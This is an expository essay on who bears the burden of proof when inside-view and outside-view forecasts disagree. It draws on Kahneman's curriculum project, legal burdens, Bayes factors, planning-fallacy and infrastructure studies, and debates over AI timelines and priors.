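# Who bears the burden of proof when inside-view and outside-view forecasts conflict

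## Inside view, outside view and burden of proof

A forecast of how long a project will take, or whether a technology will arrive by a given year, is an *inside view* if it is based on the case itself (its plan, its causes, its progress so far) and an *outside view* if it is based on how similar cases turned out. The two often disagree, sometimes by years, and each side then tends to claim that the other has the *burden of proof*, meaning the duty to give reasons for a claim and the amount of evidence needed to meet that duty. Lawyers and philosophers have long argued about such burdens, and forecasters now argue about them openly in the dispute over when advanced AI will arrive.

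### The curriculum project

The standard example is a textbook for a high-school curriculum in judgment and decision making, which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman was working on with a team in Israel in 1976. He published the story with Dan Lovallo in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993) and retold it in *Beware the ‘inside view’*, an excerpt from a later book. The team had met every Friday for about a year and had finished a detailed outline, a couple of chapters and a few trial lessons. Kahneman asked everyone to write down privately how long they would need to hand a finished draft to the Ministry of Education. The estimates ranged from one and a half to two and a half years.

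Kahneman then asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curriculum development, to think of other teams that had built a curriculum from nothing and to picture them at the same stage. Fox said that about 40% of them never finished and that the rest, as far as he could recall, took seven to ten years. When Kahneman asked how their own team compared in skills and resources, Fox rated it slightly below average. Fox knew this history but had not connected it with the forecast, and his own written estimate had been as hopeful as everyone else's. The group talked for a few minutes and carried on. It finished the textbook eight years later, but by then Kahneman had left the country and the ministry had lost its enthusiasm, and nobody ever used the book.

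The estimate of about two years was an inside view. The members knew how many chapters they planned and how long the first two had taken, and the more cautious of them probably added some months. Kahneman counts this extrapolation from the team's own pace as part of the inside view. The extrapolation misled them partly because the early chapters were easier and the team was most committed when writing them, but mainly because nobody could foresee the divorces, illnesses and quarrels with bureaucracies that later stopped work for long stretches.

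Fox's answer supplied the outside view. The teams he had in mind were the *reference class*, the set of past cases that a forecaster treats as similar to the current one. The 40% that gave up is a *base rate*, which is how often an outcome occurred in the reference class. Kahneman recommends starting with the prediction one would make knowing only the category, then adjusting it for details of the case. For example, someone guessing the height of a woman in New York City should start with the average for women in the city, and guess higher on learning that her son is the starting center of his high-school basketball team.

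One person can reach different forecasts for the same project by taking the inside view and the outside view. LessWrong's entry on the two terms gives the example of someone who completes 20% of a project a day and so, on the inside view, expects to finish in five days. But the same person may recall finishing every earlier project just before its deadline. This deadline is 30 days away, so the outside-view forecast is just under 30 days.

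The accuracy of Fox's range is weak evidence for the outside view. Kahneman himself calls the accuracy "surely a fluke" and declines to count it in the method's favor. Fox was one man searching his memory, so the case for outside views has to rest on wider evidence that plans run late.

Kahneman and Tversky (1977) had already drawn the underlying distinction between two kinds of information in *Intuitive Prediction*, a report that became a well-known paper in 1979. *Singular* information is evidence about the particular case, while *distributional* information is knowledge of how outcomes vary across similar cases. For a publisher predicting the sales of a new novel, the author, style and plot are singular information, and the sales figures of other novels are distributional. Most forecasters have some of each, and Kahneman and Tversky thought that people rely far too heavily on singular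 information, even when they have little of it.

Choosing the reference class takes judgment. The publisher could compare the novel with the same author's other books, with books on the same topic, or with hardcover novels in general. The widest class gives the best-measured distribution but may be too mixed to be informative. The author's own books are the natural comparison, but the new book's sales may fall outside their range. Changing the units sometimes makes cases comparable, as when development projects in different technologies are compared by the percentage they ran over budget rather than by their costs. Kahneman and Tversky conceded that for some questions there is almost no distributional information, such as the demand for nuclear energy in the year 2000 or the date of an effective cure for leukemia.

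### Three things a burden can be

Suppose one of the textbook writers had told Fox that the burden of proof was on him. The writer might have meant that Fox should speak next and give details of the other teams, that a few recollections were too little evidence to move anyone from two years to eight, or that the team should keep working until somebody had settled the matter. These are claims about who must give reasons next, how much evidence it takes to change a belief, and what people do while the question is open. Someone could accept any one of them and reject the others. In fact, the team never answered Fox's figures and let the project continue. Kahneman later judged that they should have quit that day, since none of them would have chosen to invest six more years at a 40% risk of failure.

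Courts have separate rules for the three burdens. The *burden of production* is the duty to put forward evidence on an issue. Nance, in *The Burdens of Proof*, explains that it can require the court to decide whether the evidence is good enough to go to the jury or other fact-finder. The *burden of persuasion* is the duty to convince that fact-finder. *Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation* (2010), a conference paper that draws on the main American evidence treatises, describes the burden of persuasion as fixed for the whole trial, while the burden of production can pass back and forth. A third, merely tactical burden falls on whichever party will probably lose if it adds nothing more. If an eyewitness places the accused at the scene, for example, the tactical burden shifts to the defense, which would be wise to produce an alibi, but the prosecution must still prove guilt.

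The amount of proof required depends on the kind of case. Most civil claims succeed on a preponderance of the evidence, usually read as "more likely than not", while a criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. If a fact-finder thinks it 80% likely that a man took his employer's money, that belief is enough for the employer to recover the money in a civil suit but, on any usual reading, too little to convict the man of theft.

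The accused goes free unless guilt is proven, and this too is separate from what anyone believes. In *Putting the Burden of Proof in Its Place*, the philosophers Dare and Kingsbury (2008) stress that a court presuming innocence acts as if the accused were innocent and takes no position on whether he is. They cite the New Zealand case of Chris Fowlie, the president of a campaign to reform the marijuana laws. Police had found marijuana in his pocket, but the judge ruled the search unreasonable, excluded the evidence and dismissed the charge, which didn't require anyone in court to believe that he had no marijuana.

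### Whether legal burdens carry over to ordinary argument

In a 2007 paper, the psychologists Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford complained of a "hasty transference" of legal concepts to everyday argument, and thought that most of these concepts should be used only in court. A trial has to end in a practical decision, so it needs a threshold for the evidence to meet. In a discussion the aim is often just to raise or lower someone's degree of belief, and nothing special happens when that belief passes 50% or 95%. Without a threshold, it is hard to say what a burden of proof would consist of.

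*Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation* counters this with an example from the American jurist John Henry Wigmore. A wants M to invest in A's property, and B wants M to keep out. M will invest only on learning that the property is profitable. If nobody offers an argument, M won't invest and B gets the outcome B wanted, so A alone bears the risk of failing to persuade. The burden is plainly uneven, even though no court is involved. But M has a decision to make, which is the feature that Hahn and Oaksford picked out in the law. If there were no investment to decide on, and A and B were merely curious about whether the property would be profitable, it would no longer be clear why A should bear a heavier burden than B. The example seems to show that the burden depends on there being a decision to make, which is compatible with most of what Hahn and Oaksford said.

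Dare and Kingsbury reach a similar conclusion by asking what each practice is for. They argue that one side may bear a heavier burden only where that serves the practice's aim. In a formal debate the aim is to display skill, so a bad argument stands until the other team rebuts it. In criminal law the aim is largely to protect rights, and in matters of safety it is to avoid one particular kind of error. A handyman whose ladder is too short may fairly ask a householder to show that theirs is safe, because "better a hundred gutters go uncleaned than one gutter-cleaner falls". Where the aim is truth, they think everyone has the same duty to give reasons, because holding one view to a lower standard doesn't make people more likely to find the right answer.

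Dare and Kingsbury take a cautionary example from medicine. In 1983 the Australian doctors Barry Marshall and Robin Warren began reporting a link between a bacterium, *H. pylori*, and stomach inflammation and ulcers. At the time, doctors blamed these conditions on excess acid. The national gastroenterology society refused only eight of the 67 reports submitted for its annual meeting, and Marshall's was one of them. A controlled trial in 1988 clearly showed the bacterium's role, but the US National Institutes of Health did not accept antibiotics as the default treatment until 1994. Dare and Kingsbury say the profession was wrong to treat the acid theory as a view to be kept until overwhelming evidence refuted it.

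Many scientists would reply that new theories should face a heavier burden of proof. Dare and Kingsbury answer that the burden is equal, but proponents of a new theory have more of the work left to do. Defenders of an established theory can cite evidence that others have already gathered and tested, while proponents of a new one still have to gather theirs. This seems right, and it matters for forecasting because someone who cites a base rate is also citing past observations. The base rate deserves weight for the evidence those observations provide, but no extra weight merely because it came first.

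According to one critic, the acid treatments for ulcers in the 1980s were safe and healed about 95% of patients within several weeks, while the antibiotics had real side effects. A doctor at the time could therefore have been right to hold off prescribing antibiotics, even if he was wrong to doubt the bacterial theory.

They also allow some exceptions in which an uneven burden helps people find the truth. Tax authorities make taxpayers prove their income because taxpayers hold the records. A used-car buyer has to look for faults because the seller has a motive to hide them. The tax rule applies fairly directly to forecasting, where whoever has built a detailed model of the case is best placed to explain it.

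Aijaz, McKeown-Green and Webster (2013), in *Burdens of Proof and the Case for Unevenness*, explain why Dare and Kingsbury's conclusion sounds odd to people who see uneven burdens everywhere. They separate a requirement to *possess* enough evidence for one's view from a requirement to *provide* it in discussion. When truth is the only aim, the requirement to possess evidence is always even, because whatever raises the probability of a claim lowers the probability of its denial by the same amount. The requirement to provide evidence is often uneven because people have limited time. If someone remarks that dinosaurs are extinct, nobody asks for a citation, but anyone who denies it can expect to be asked why. Such conventions are rules of thumb that keep a discussion orderly by settling who should give evidence next. A forecaster who shows that the other side should give evidence next has not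 made their own forecast more probable.

### Measuring the burden with Bayes' rule

The amount of evidence needed to change a belief can be given as a number. Call the claim *H* and the new evidence *E*. The *prior* is the probability one gives to *H* before counting *E*. Odds are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, so 20% is odds of 1 to 4. In its odds form, Bayes' rule is

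$$\frac{P(H\mid E)}{P(\text{not-}H\mid E)}=\frac{P(E\mid H)}{P(E\mid \text{not-}H)}\times\frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not-}H)}$$

The left side is the odds after seeing the evidence, and the last term is the odds before seeing it. The term between them is the *Bayes factor*, which is how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

A belief of 5% is odds of 1 to 19, and a belief of 50% is odds of 1 to 1, so moving someone from 5% to 50% takes a Bayes factor of 19. Moving them from 5% to 90%, which is odds of 9 to 1, takes a factor of 171. Reaching 50% takes a factor of only 4 from a prior of 20%, but 99 from a prior of 1%. The Bayes factors of separate pieces of evidence multiply if the pieces are independent given whether the claim is true, so three pieces with a factor of 3 each give a combined factor of 27.

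The rule treats both sides alike, so someone who starts at 95% needs evidence of the same strength, pointing the other way, to come down to 50%. In this sense a heavy burden is a low prior, and people who disagree about the burden are disagreeing about where the prior should come from. Kahneman and Tversky warned against treating the prior and the base rate as the same thing. Information is distributional if it describes a class of cases, whereas a prior is whatever one believed before the next piece of evidence came in. The textbook writers knew about their own project before they heard the base rate, but the order would not have affected their final estimate if they had weighed everything properly.

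Their case also shows what kind of evidence can meet the burden of proof. Fox could recall no team that had finished in under seven years. Suppose, for illustration, that his record justified a 5% chance of finishing within two and a half. To reach even odds, the writers needed evidence 19 times as likely in a team that would finish on time as in one that would not. They had an outline, two chapters and a sense of good progress. But Fox had been comparing them with teams at the same stage, which presumably had similar work to show and went on to take seven years or more. Evidence that the slow teams also had gives a Bayes factor close to 1, however encouraging it feels to the team. An advantage that the other teams lacked would have helped, but when Kahneman asked about that, the answer counted slightly against them.

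Odds also help answer an argument made in most quarrels over the burden of proof, that a claim stands because nobody has shown it to be false. Logic textbooks class this as a fallacy, the argument from ignorance, although scientists routinely draw conclusions from negative evidence. Bayindir and co-authors at Cardiff University present experimental evidence for a Bayesian explanation of this discrepancy that Oaksford and Hahn proposed in 2004. If an inspection detects nine in ten faulty ladders and never condemns a sound one, a clean report is ten times as likely from a sound ladder as from a faulty one. If nobody has inspected the ladder, a lack of complaints is about equally likely whether it is sound or faulty, so it barely changes the odds.

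### AI timelines as the running case

A timeline, in the AI debate, is a probability distribution over the date at which a stated level of AI arrives. The level may be artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at nearly all cognitive tasks, or transformative AI, which would change the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. The meaning of a "short" timeline has changed over the years, so the word means little without dates. Those who expect such systems soon argue mainly from particulars, such as the computing power used in training, measured gains in what the systems can do, and the prospect of AI speeding up AI research. Those who expect them later tend to cite records, such as how rarely anything has transformed the world economy and how earlier predictions of human-level machines turned out. Nobody can do what Seymour Fox did for the textbook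 team and recall how similar projects went, because nobody has seen AGI built before. As with the leukemia cure, there is plenty of singular information and very little that is clearly distributional, so the parties pick different reference classes. They also disagree about which view a method belongs to. Extending a measured trend in AI progress is much like the textbook team's inside-view projection from its first two chapters, yet some forecasters call it an outside view, in one of the looser uses of the term mentioned on LessWrong. People who demand that believers in short timelines prove their case may be asking them to publish their reasoning, claiming that the case needs a Bayes factor of 19 or 99, or proposing that governments do nothing in the meantime.

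## The case for putting the burden on whoever departs from the base rate

People who ask believers in short timelines to prove their case usually reason that a detailed account of how something will happen persuades people more than it should, because they judge it by how well the steps fit together. The base rate, in this argument, already includes the strikes, illnesses and design faults that held up earlier cases, even though nobody foresaw them. They conclude that the base rate should stand until whoever claims an exception shows what makes the present case different.

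In his post *Planning Fallacy*, Eliezer Yudkowsky tells people to ask how long similar projects took and to ignore everything special about their own. He warns that the answer will sound "hideously long" and will seem to miss all the reasons why this project should go faster, but he insists, "This answer is true. Deal with it." He limits the advice to projects broadly similar to a class of earlier ones. A forecast of AGI may not meet that condition, although the textbook project did.

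The argument is about accuracy as well as who has to give reasons. If it is sound, people who consult the record of similar cases should forecast better than people who reason from their plans. Researchers have tested this in several settings.

### Predicting one's own work

Tversky and Kahneman published an experiment in 1983 that shows how a story can mislead even professional forecasters. One group judged the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations the following year. Another group judged the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and that suspension. The second group gave the higher probability, which can't be right because any year that contains both events also contains the suspension. Adding the invasion made the prediction less likely to come true, even though it made the suspension easier to imagine.

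Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, studied people's habit of confidently expecting their own project to go to plan while knowing that most similar projects ran late. In the first of their five studies, 37 Canadian psychology students near the end of an honors thesis predicted when they would submit it. Those who finished while the researchers were still keeping records had expected to take 33.9 days on average and took 55.5. Fewer than a third of the students met their best estimate, and fewer than half met even the date they had given for the case where everything went as badly as it possibly could.

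The second study covered smaller tasks, such as writing an essay or fixing a bicycle, that students intended to finish within a week. Schoolwork took 10.7 days instead of the predicted 5.8, and other tasks took 9.2 days instead of 5.0, although the students had felt 70% to 74% sure of their dates. Students who knew that the researchers would check their accuracy were just as optimistic as the rest, so a wish to look good probably doesn't explain the error.

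In the third study, 78 students thought aloud while predicting when they would finish an assignment. About 71% of their thoughts were plans for the work, 3% were about possible problems, and 1% were about past problems. This fits the claim that people forecast by telling themselves a story in which things go well. Students who finished on time were not significantly more likely to have mentioned past experience, so the study doesn't show that thinking about the past would have helped. But so few students mentioned it that the study could hardly have detected a benefit.

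Buehler and colleagues therefore tested the remedy directly. They gave 123 students a computer exercise that took about an hour and was due in one or two weeks, and the computer secretly logged when each student finished. Some students only predicted when they would finish. Others first recalled how close to the deadline they had usually finished such assignments. The rest also worked out the finishing date this implied for the new exercise and described how they might come to finish on that date.

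Recalling the past did little on its own. Students who only recalled it predicted 5.3 days and took 6.3, while students who simply predicted said 5.5 and took 6.8. Students who connected their past with the new exercise predicted 7.0 days and took 7.0, and 60% of them finished on time, compared with 29% of those who simply predicted. But their typical miss was 1.9 days, about the same as the 1.8 for students who simply predicted. Connecting the two made some students too pessimistic, and in the average their errors canceled out those of students who were still too optimistic.

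The students would have done worse still if they had adopted their base rate outright. They remembered usually finishing about a day before a deadline. Forecasts based on that memory would have been about two and a half days too late on average, while their unaided forecasts were only 1.3 days too early. Buehler and colleagues conceded that they had no compelling evidence that people can use memories of past performance to make more accurate estimates.

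In the fifth study, another 123 students predicted when the unaided students would finish. These observers paid much more attention to the record, and their predictions were 1.7 days too pessimistic. Some observers saw only the students' written plans, which made their predictions earlier by less than a day. People seem to find a detailed plan most persuasive when they have to carry it out themselves.

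The optimism is well established. *Backward planning*, a later paper on the same problem, cites findings of it across personal, academic and work-related tasks. Who makes the forecast also matters. The head of a laboratory who promises AGI by a certain year is in much the same position as the thesis writers. But many people with short timelines are not building anything, so they are more like the observers, who overestimated how long the work would take.

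### Budgets for roads and railways

Large public works provide a longer record, since planners have to state a budget that can later be compared with the final cost. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, presented the first practical use of Kahneman's advice in this field, under the name *reference class forecasting*. Flyvbjerg and his colleagues had already found that nine in ten of 258 transport projects in 20 countries cost more than planned. The average overrun was 45% for rail, 34% for bridges and tunnels, and 20% for roads. Conversable Economist's *Infrastructure projects history of understated costs and overstated benefits* (2021) summarizes a larger collection of 2,062 public projects in 104 countries from 1927 to 2013. On average, planners underestimated costs and overstated benefits in all eight types of project.

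*Survival of the Unfittest* (2013) describes reference class forecasting in three steps. The forecaster chooses a reference class, works out how outcomes varied across it, and places the new project within that range. The forecaster doesn't have to predict specific mishaps. *The Oxford Olympics Study 2016* (2016) notes that Kahneman considered using this method the most important advice for making forecasts more accurate.

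Britain made the method compulsory for major projects in 2003, and Park (2021) examined the results in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*. Before the rule, a review for the British Treasury had found an average overrun of 38% across 50 large projects. Park found an average of 5% across 39 transport projects approved after 2003 and completed before 2019. British planners set budgets meant to be enough half the time, and 62% of the projects stayed within them. American planners, who didn't use the method, set budgets meant to be enough 70% of the time, but only 53% of 68 projects stayed within theirs.

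This is probably the best evidence that base rates capture obstacles nobody has listed. But part of the improvement is automatic, because the method adds money to a budget in line with past overruns, and a bigger budget is harder to exceed. Like the students who had connected past and present, the British planners had removed most of their bias, but their individual forecasts were still often far off. Final costs ranged from 58% under budget to 176% over, a wider spread than in the American sample. Park's comparison also leaves out cost increases that came before the design was complete and projects that the government canceled.

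Academics also disagree about why the overruns occur. Flyvbjerg blames a mixture of honest optimism and *strategic misrepresentation*, in which planners quote a low figure to win approval. TransportXtra's *Academics clash on causes of transport cost overruns* reports critics' objections that this is a false choice between error and lying, that there are many other explanations, and that Flyvbjerg never examined the motives for lying empirically.

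If lying explains much of the overruns, they would justify asking for more evidence from people who profit when others believe their forecasts, but not distrusting inside views as such. Park found a hint of this in projects with private finance, where investors had little reason to understate costs. Those projects overran by an average of only 1% before the rule and 9% after it, but there were just 11 projects before and 8 after, too few to settle anything.

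### Forecasting tournaments

The Good Judgment Project, which the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led, is closer to the forecasting in the AI debate because its participants predicted events they did not control. It competed in a tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, ran from 2011 to 2015. *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019) reviews the results. The project's thousands of volunteers gave probabilities for hundreds of questions, mostly about geopolitics, and the organizers scored them by how far each probability was from what happened. The project beat the official control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second.

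The organizers also gave some volunteers, chosen at random, about an hour of training. It covered comparison classes and base rates, averaging forecasts, using statistical models and avoiding common biases. The trained volunteers were more accurate in all four years. Because the lessons were taught together, the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from base rates. But trained volunteers could tag their explanations with the principles they had used, and the use of comparison classes was the only principle with a significant positive correlation with accuracy. That may be partly because some questions have an obvious comparison class, which makes them easier.

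Kokotajlo also describes an earlier tournament of Tetlock's, from 1987 to 2003, in which every group of experts did worse than simple formulas. Some of these formulas merely extended the existing trend in each case. Kokotajlo counts their success as evidence for the outside view, in the looser sense that includes trends. The result is evidence against relying on experts with elaborate theories, but it isn't evidence for preferring a base rate to a trend, and people with short timelines often argue from trends.

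The questions in the IARPA tournament concerned events more than a month but less than a year away, and the organizers chose ones for which a reasonable answer would lie between 10% and 90%. This avoided the claims people call extraordinary, so success in the tournament is weak evidence about how to treat a prior of 1%. Kokotajlo acknowledged that the research does not directly show whether reference classes help with questions about advanced AI. He still recommended using them more, because volunteers who did well on one sort of question tended to do well on others, which suggests a general skill.

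Tetlock, like Kahneman, advises forecasters to start with the outside view and then adjust it. This is milder than a burden of proof because they can adjust a little for weak evidence and a lot for strong evidence, without first having to meet a threshold.

None of this evidence is about forecasts made decades ahead for a technology that nobody has built. The students' tasks took days or weeks. The transport projects took years, but people had built roads, railways, bridges and tunnels many times before. There is a good case that someone planning a familiar kind of project should start from the record and say why their own project will be different. Extending this rule to AGI also assumes that some record shows how much delay unforeseen obstacles usually cause. AI research surely has such obstacles, but it has also had unforeseen advances, and there are no completed AGI projects to show how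 the two balance out.

### Extraordinary claims

A second argument for the same burden, which doesn't depend on planners' mistakes, is that "extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence", a sentence the astronomer Carl Sagan made famous in his 1980 television series *Cosmos*. The idea goes back at least to David Hume, who wrote in 1748 that testimony could establish a miracle only if it would be even more miraculous for the testimony to be false. In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace expressed a similar idea as a calculation.

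In terms of Bayes' rule, an extraordinary claim is one with a very low prior, and extraordinary evidence is evidence with a very large Bayes factor. A claim with a prior of one in a million needs a factor of about a million to reach even odds. The evidence can be of any kind. Six independent observations, each ten times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, would be enough.

Laplace's examples show how easily people can misapply the rule. Suppose a witness who is wrong one time in ten sees a ball drawn from an urn containing 999 black balls and one white one, and reports that it was white. In 10,000 such draws, the ball would be white about 10 times, and the witness would correctly report white about 9 times. The ball would be black about 9,990 times, and the witness would wrongly report white about 999 times. A report of white would therefore be right less than 1% of the time.

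Now suppose the urn holds balls numbered from 1 to 1,000 and the same witness reports number 79. Drawing that ball also had a probability of one in a thousand, yet the report is 90% likely to be right. A mistaken witness could have named any of 999 wrong numbers and would rarely have named 79, so the Bayes factor is almost 9,000, compared with only 9 for the report of a white ball. Ordinary testimony can therefore be extraordinary evidence if a mistake would rarely produce the same report.

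The word "extraordinary" can also lead people to treat a strange claim as an improbable one. Hume discussed an Indian prince who refused to believe the first reports he heard of frost. Hume thought the prince had reasoned fairly, but added that frost was not contrary to the prince's experience. The prince had only seen water in a hot country, so his observations had little bearing on what water does during a Russian winter. The claim was strange to him because he lacked relevant observations, which was a reason to be unsure. To deny it confidently, he would have needed to see water stay liquid in severe cold.

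Both uses of "extraordinary" appear in a discussion from January 2026. The philosopher Chappell (2026) argued in *The Basic Argument for AI Safety* that we should take seriously the possibility of artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. A commenter called fergusq, an AI researcher by their own account, objected that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence and that "the burden of proof lays on the person making the claim". Another commenter, David Mathers, replied that AGI within a century is not extraordinary in the way that a supernatural event, or even Scotland winning the next football World Cup, would be. It breaks no known law of nature, and technology can change a great deal in a few decades, as aircraft did between 1900 and 1960.

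Mathers seems right that AGI is not extraordinary merely because it is unfamiliar. But his reply is about AGI within a hundred years, and the probability for the next five or ten must be lower. Someone could agree with him about the century and still think a near-term forecast needs strong evidence.

### Presumption and the record of grand claims

Some people who put the burden on whoever departs from the base rate appeal to the status quo. The classic source is *Elements of Rhetoric* (1828), by the English logician and clergyman Richard Whately. He held that existing institutions have a *presumption* in their favor, meaning that they stand until someone gives a sufficient reason against them. He argued that change is not good in itself, so anyone who demands a change should justify it.

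Whately's rule is about what to do, and in later editions he warned readers not to mistake a presumption for "a preponderance of probability". A presumption in favor of an old law is no reason to predict that the law will survive the year. Similarly, the absence of AGI today may be a reason to keep current policies until somebody argues for new ones, but it doesn't show how likely AGI is by 2035. Even as a guide to action, the rule doesn't clearly favor one side in the AI debate. Opponents of new regulation can say that regulators are proposing the change, while supporters can say that the companies are, since they are trying to build something that has never existed.

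Another argument is that nearly all the people who announced that the world was about to change completely were wrong. Prophets have given dates for the end of the world, and inventors and investors have promised revolutions. If only one such claim in a thousand came true, a new one would need evidence with a Bayes factor of 999 to reach even odds.

The argument has some force, since anyone who says that the next ten years will be the most important in history should want to know how often people have said so before. But nobody has a proper count, and the figure would depend heavily on which claims were included. A class that includes every religious prophecy will have a far lower success rate than one limited to scientists' predictions of things that known physics allows. In 1940, the claim that a single bomb could destroy a city belonged to the class of grand and frightening predictions,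 and it came true within five years. The physicists who made it had evidence from uranium experiments, while the failed prophets had no comparable evidence.

A poor record counts most heavily against testimony. In a comment on Chappell's post, Yarrow Bouchard argued that the community most closely associated with predictions of near-term AGI has often held extreme and false beliefs, so its confidence should carry little weight. If Bouchard is right, the word of its members, like that of a witness who is often wrong, has a Bayes factor close to 1. The evidence they cite may still be good, because a measurement of what an AI system can do is no less reliable when an unreliable person cites it. Mathers replied that he had been thinking mainly of experts outside that community, such as the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

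### The demand for proof in the AI debate

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who invests in AI companies, made perhaps the best-known demand for proof in his essay *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023). He called the fear that AI will destroy humanity unscientific and asked, "What is the testable hypothesis? What would falsify the hypothesis?" He complained that the questions mostly went unanswered, apart from "You can't prove it won't happen!"

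That would indeed be a bad answer, because it is an argument from ignorance. Andreessen was also right that people who predict a catastrophe should say what they expect to see along the way. But he applied this standard only to them. In the same essay he asserted that AI has no goals and doesn't want to kill anyone because it isn't alive, and he proposed no test for that claim either.

Probabilities are also awkward to falsify. Bouchard pointed out that someone who gives AGI a 2% chance within a decade can still claim to have been right if the decade passes without it. But if AGI arrives, someone who gave it 0.002% can say that unlikely things sometimes happen. Tournaments deal with this by scoring each forecaster on many questions. For a single event such as AGI's arrival, the nearest substitute is to find earlier events on which the two sides disagree.

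In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down arguments about AI from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast, including 209 conclusions about existential risk. Guests on opposite sides disagreed mainly about forecasts and about what would cause what, and rarely about current facts. For example, the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy agree on the current state of the technology but disagree about how fast new capabilities will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure. Showing either of them what AI can do today would probably not settle much, but it would be fair to ask both to state what they expect over the next year or two.

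The commenter fergusq went further than Andreessen by giving a figure. They proposed "way less than 1%" as a reasonable prior for ASI arriving in any single decade, and saw little or no evidence to raise it. If this prior is right, anyone forecasting short timelines bears a very heavy burden of proof, so the basis for the figure matters.

fergusq's figure of less than 1% for this decade might come from spreading the probability evenly over all the decades in which ASI could arrive. That would require more than a hundred decades, with ASI no more likely to arrive in this one than in the decade starting in 2900. The figure might instead be a constant chance for each decade in which ASI hasn't yet arrived. At 1% a decade, the chance of ASI is about 10% within a century and takes almost 700 years to reach 50%. At 0.1% a decade, it takes almost 7,000 years. These are bold claims about the distant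 future, and fergusq offered nothing to support them.

The record of AI research doesn't support the figure either. Researchers have worked on AI for about seven decades without producing ASI. If the chance of success were 1% a decade, seven failures in a row would occur 93% of the time, and if it were 5%, they would occur 70% of the time. The Bayes factor between the two is only about 1.3, so the record is very weak evidence for one rate over the other. Counting all of human history would give a much lower rate, but most of that history is barely relevant because nobody had a computer. Calculated priors for AI vary widely, depending on which attempts the forecaster counts.

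Mathers disagreed with fergusq, but his own figure was no better grounded. Both were mostly guessing, and their guesses were not very far apart. Mathers supposed a 25% chance of AGI over the next hundred years, though he admitted this might be far too high. That is 2.5% a decade if every decade is equally likely. He divided this by five to be cautious and got 0.5% for the next decade, which he still thought was enough to worry about.

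Chappell objected to treating all decades alike, because he thought ASI was disproportionately likely in a decade that follows extraordinary progress in AI and in which a fair number of experts think it could come soon. He argued that it would be surprising if ASI arrived either before any such signs or centuries after them. fergusq replied that the progress was less impressive than it looked, since neural networks and the main ways of training them are old ideas. They counted only one major innovation in the past decade, the 2017 Transformer design on which current language models rely. They also cited Ada Lovelace, who warned in 1843 against exaggerated ideas of what Charles Babbage's planned computer could do. Computing must have seemed to be advancing quickly then, but another century passed before anyone completed a general-purpose electronic computer. Chappell answered that Lovelace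 could have been 99% sure of an obstacle ahead and still allowed a 1% chance of rapid progress, which was all he was asking for.

fergusq then said that everything came down to whether current technology is relevant to ASI. They thought it was not, because language models lack what they called learning-planning, the ability to notice what one can't do and learn it efficiently. This may be correct, but it is an inside view, since it rests on the particulars of how these systems work. The very low probability depends on it. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10% chance that current methods are relevant after all and that, if they are, ASI has a 10% chance of arriving this decade. These two numbers alone give a probability of 1%. To stay far below that, fergusq needs to be very sure of their own reading of the details, and overconfidence of that kind is the main reason for preferring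 base rates in the first place.

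## How heavy the burden on short timelines is when the priors are calculated

fergusq's figure of "way less than 1%" a decade was a guess, so it can't settle how heavy the burden of proof on short timelines ought to be. In August 2021 Holden Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, tried to calculate it. Karnofsky was then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, a foundation whose analyses supplied most of the research he used. By transformative AI he meant, in practice, systems that could automate essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. He gave this a probability of more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. Those were his views in 2021, when 2036 was fifteen years away. It is now ten years away, and much of the argument is about even earlier dates.

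Karnofsky at first found such forecasts too wild to believe without very good arguments. He still called that reaction reasonable, and he tried to state it precisely. When a founder says their start-up will be the next Google, a listener may find no flaw in the business plan and still not believe it, because almost none of the huge number of start-ups become anything like Google. That fact supplies a prior, and the founder has to show what makes this start-up different. Karnofsky looked for equivalent facts about transformative AI and asked how far his forecasts were from the prior each one implied. He considered the number of centuries in human history, the decades of failed attempts to build AGI, and the normal pace of economic growth. He also considered the history of AI hype, but thought it justified no massive burden of proof.

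### One century among thousands

The burden is heaviest when the prior is calculated by counting centuries or people. In *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (2020), MacAskill argued against the philosopher Derek Parfit's claim that we live at the most important time in history. In an earlier version of the argument, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019), MacAskill wrote that effective altruists who care most about the very long run generally gave the claim a probability above 10%.

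MacAskill measures people's influence by how much good they could expect to do by spending a given amount of resources directly. He thinks people should start by treating themselves as a random draw from everyone who will ever live. For example, a random Scot has a 100 in 5.4 million chance of being one of the 100 funniest people in Scotland. If a hundred trillion people are still to come, the chance of being among the million most influential is one in 100 million. Raising that to one in ten takes evidence with a Bayes factor of about 10 million. A well-run medical trial that only just reaches statistical significance gives a factor of about 3, and MacAskill saw no reason to give the informal arguments about AI and other dangers much more weight than that. Reaching 10 million would take about 15 independent results of that strength.

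MacAskill also calls the claim "fishy", which he distinguishes from improbable. Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards has a probability of about one in 10<sup>68</sup>, yet people who look at the cards believe the order they see. If the cards are in perfect order, the likelier explanation is that nobody shuffled them. Laplace's two urns illustrate the same point, that a report deserves less trust if a mistake would often have produced it. MacAskill thinks mistakes could easily convince people they live at a decisive moment, because current events are more vivid to them than past or future ones, and because people who want action on a danger have a motive to find it urgent.

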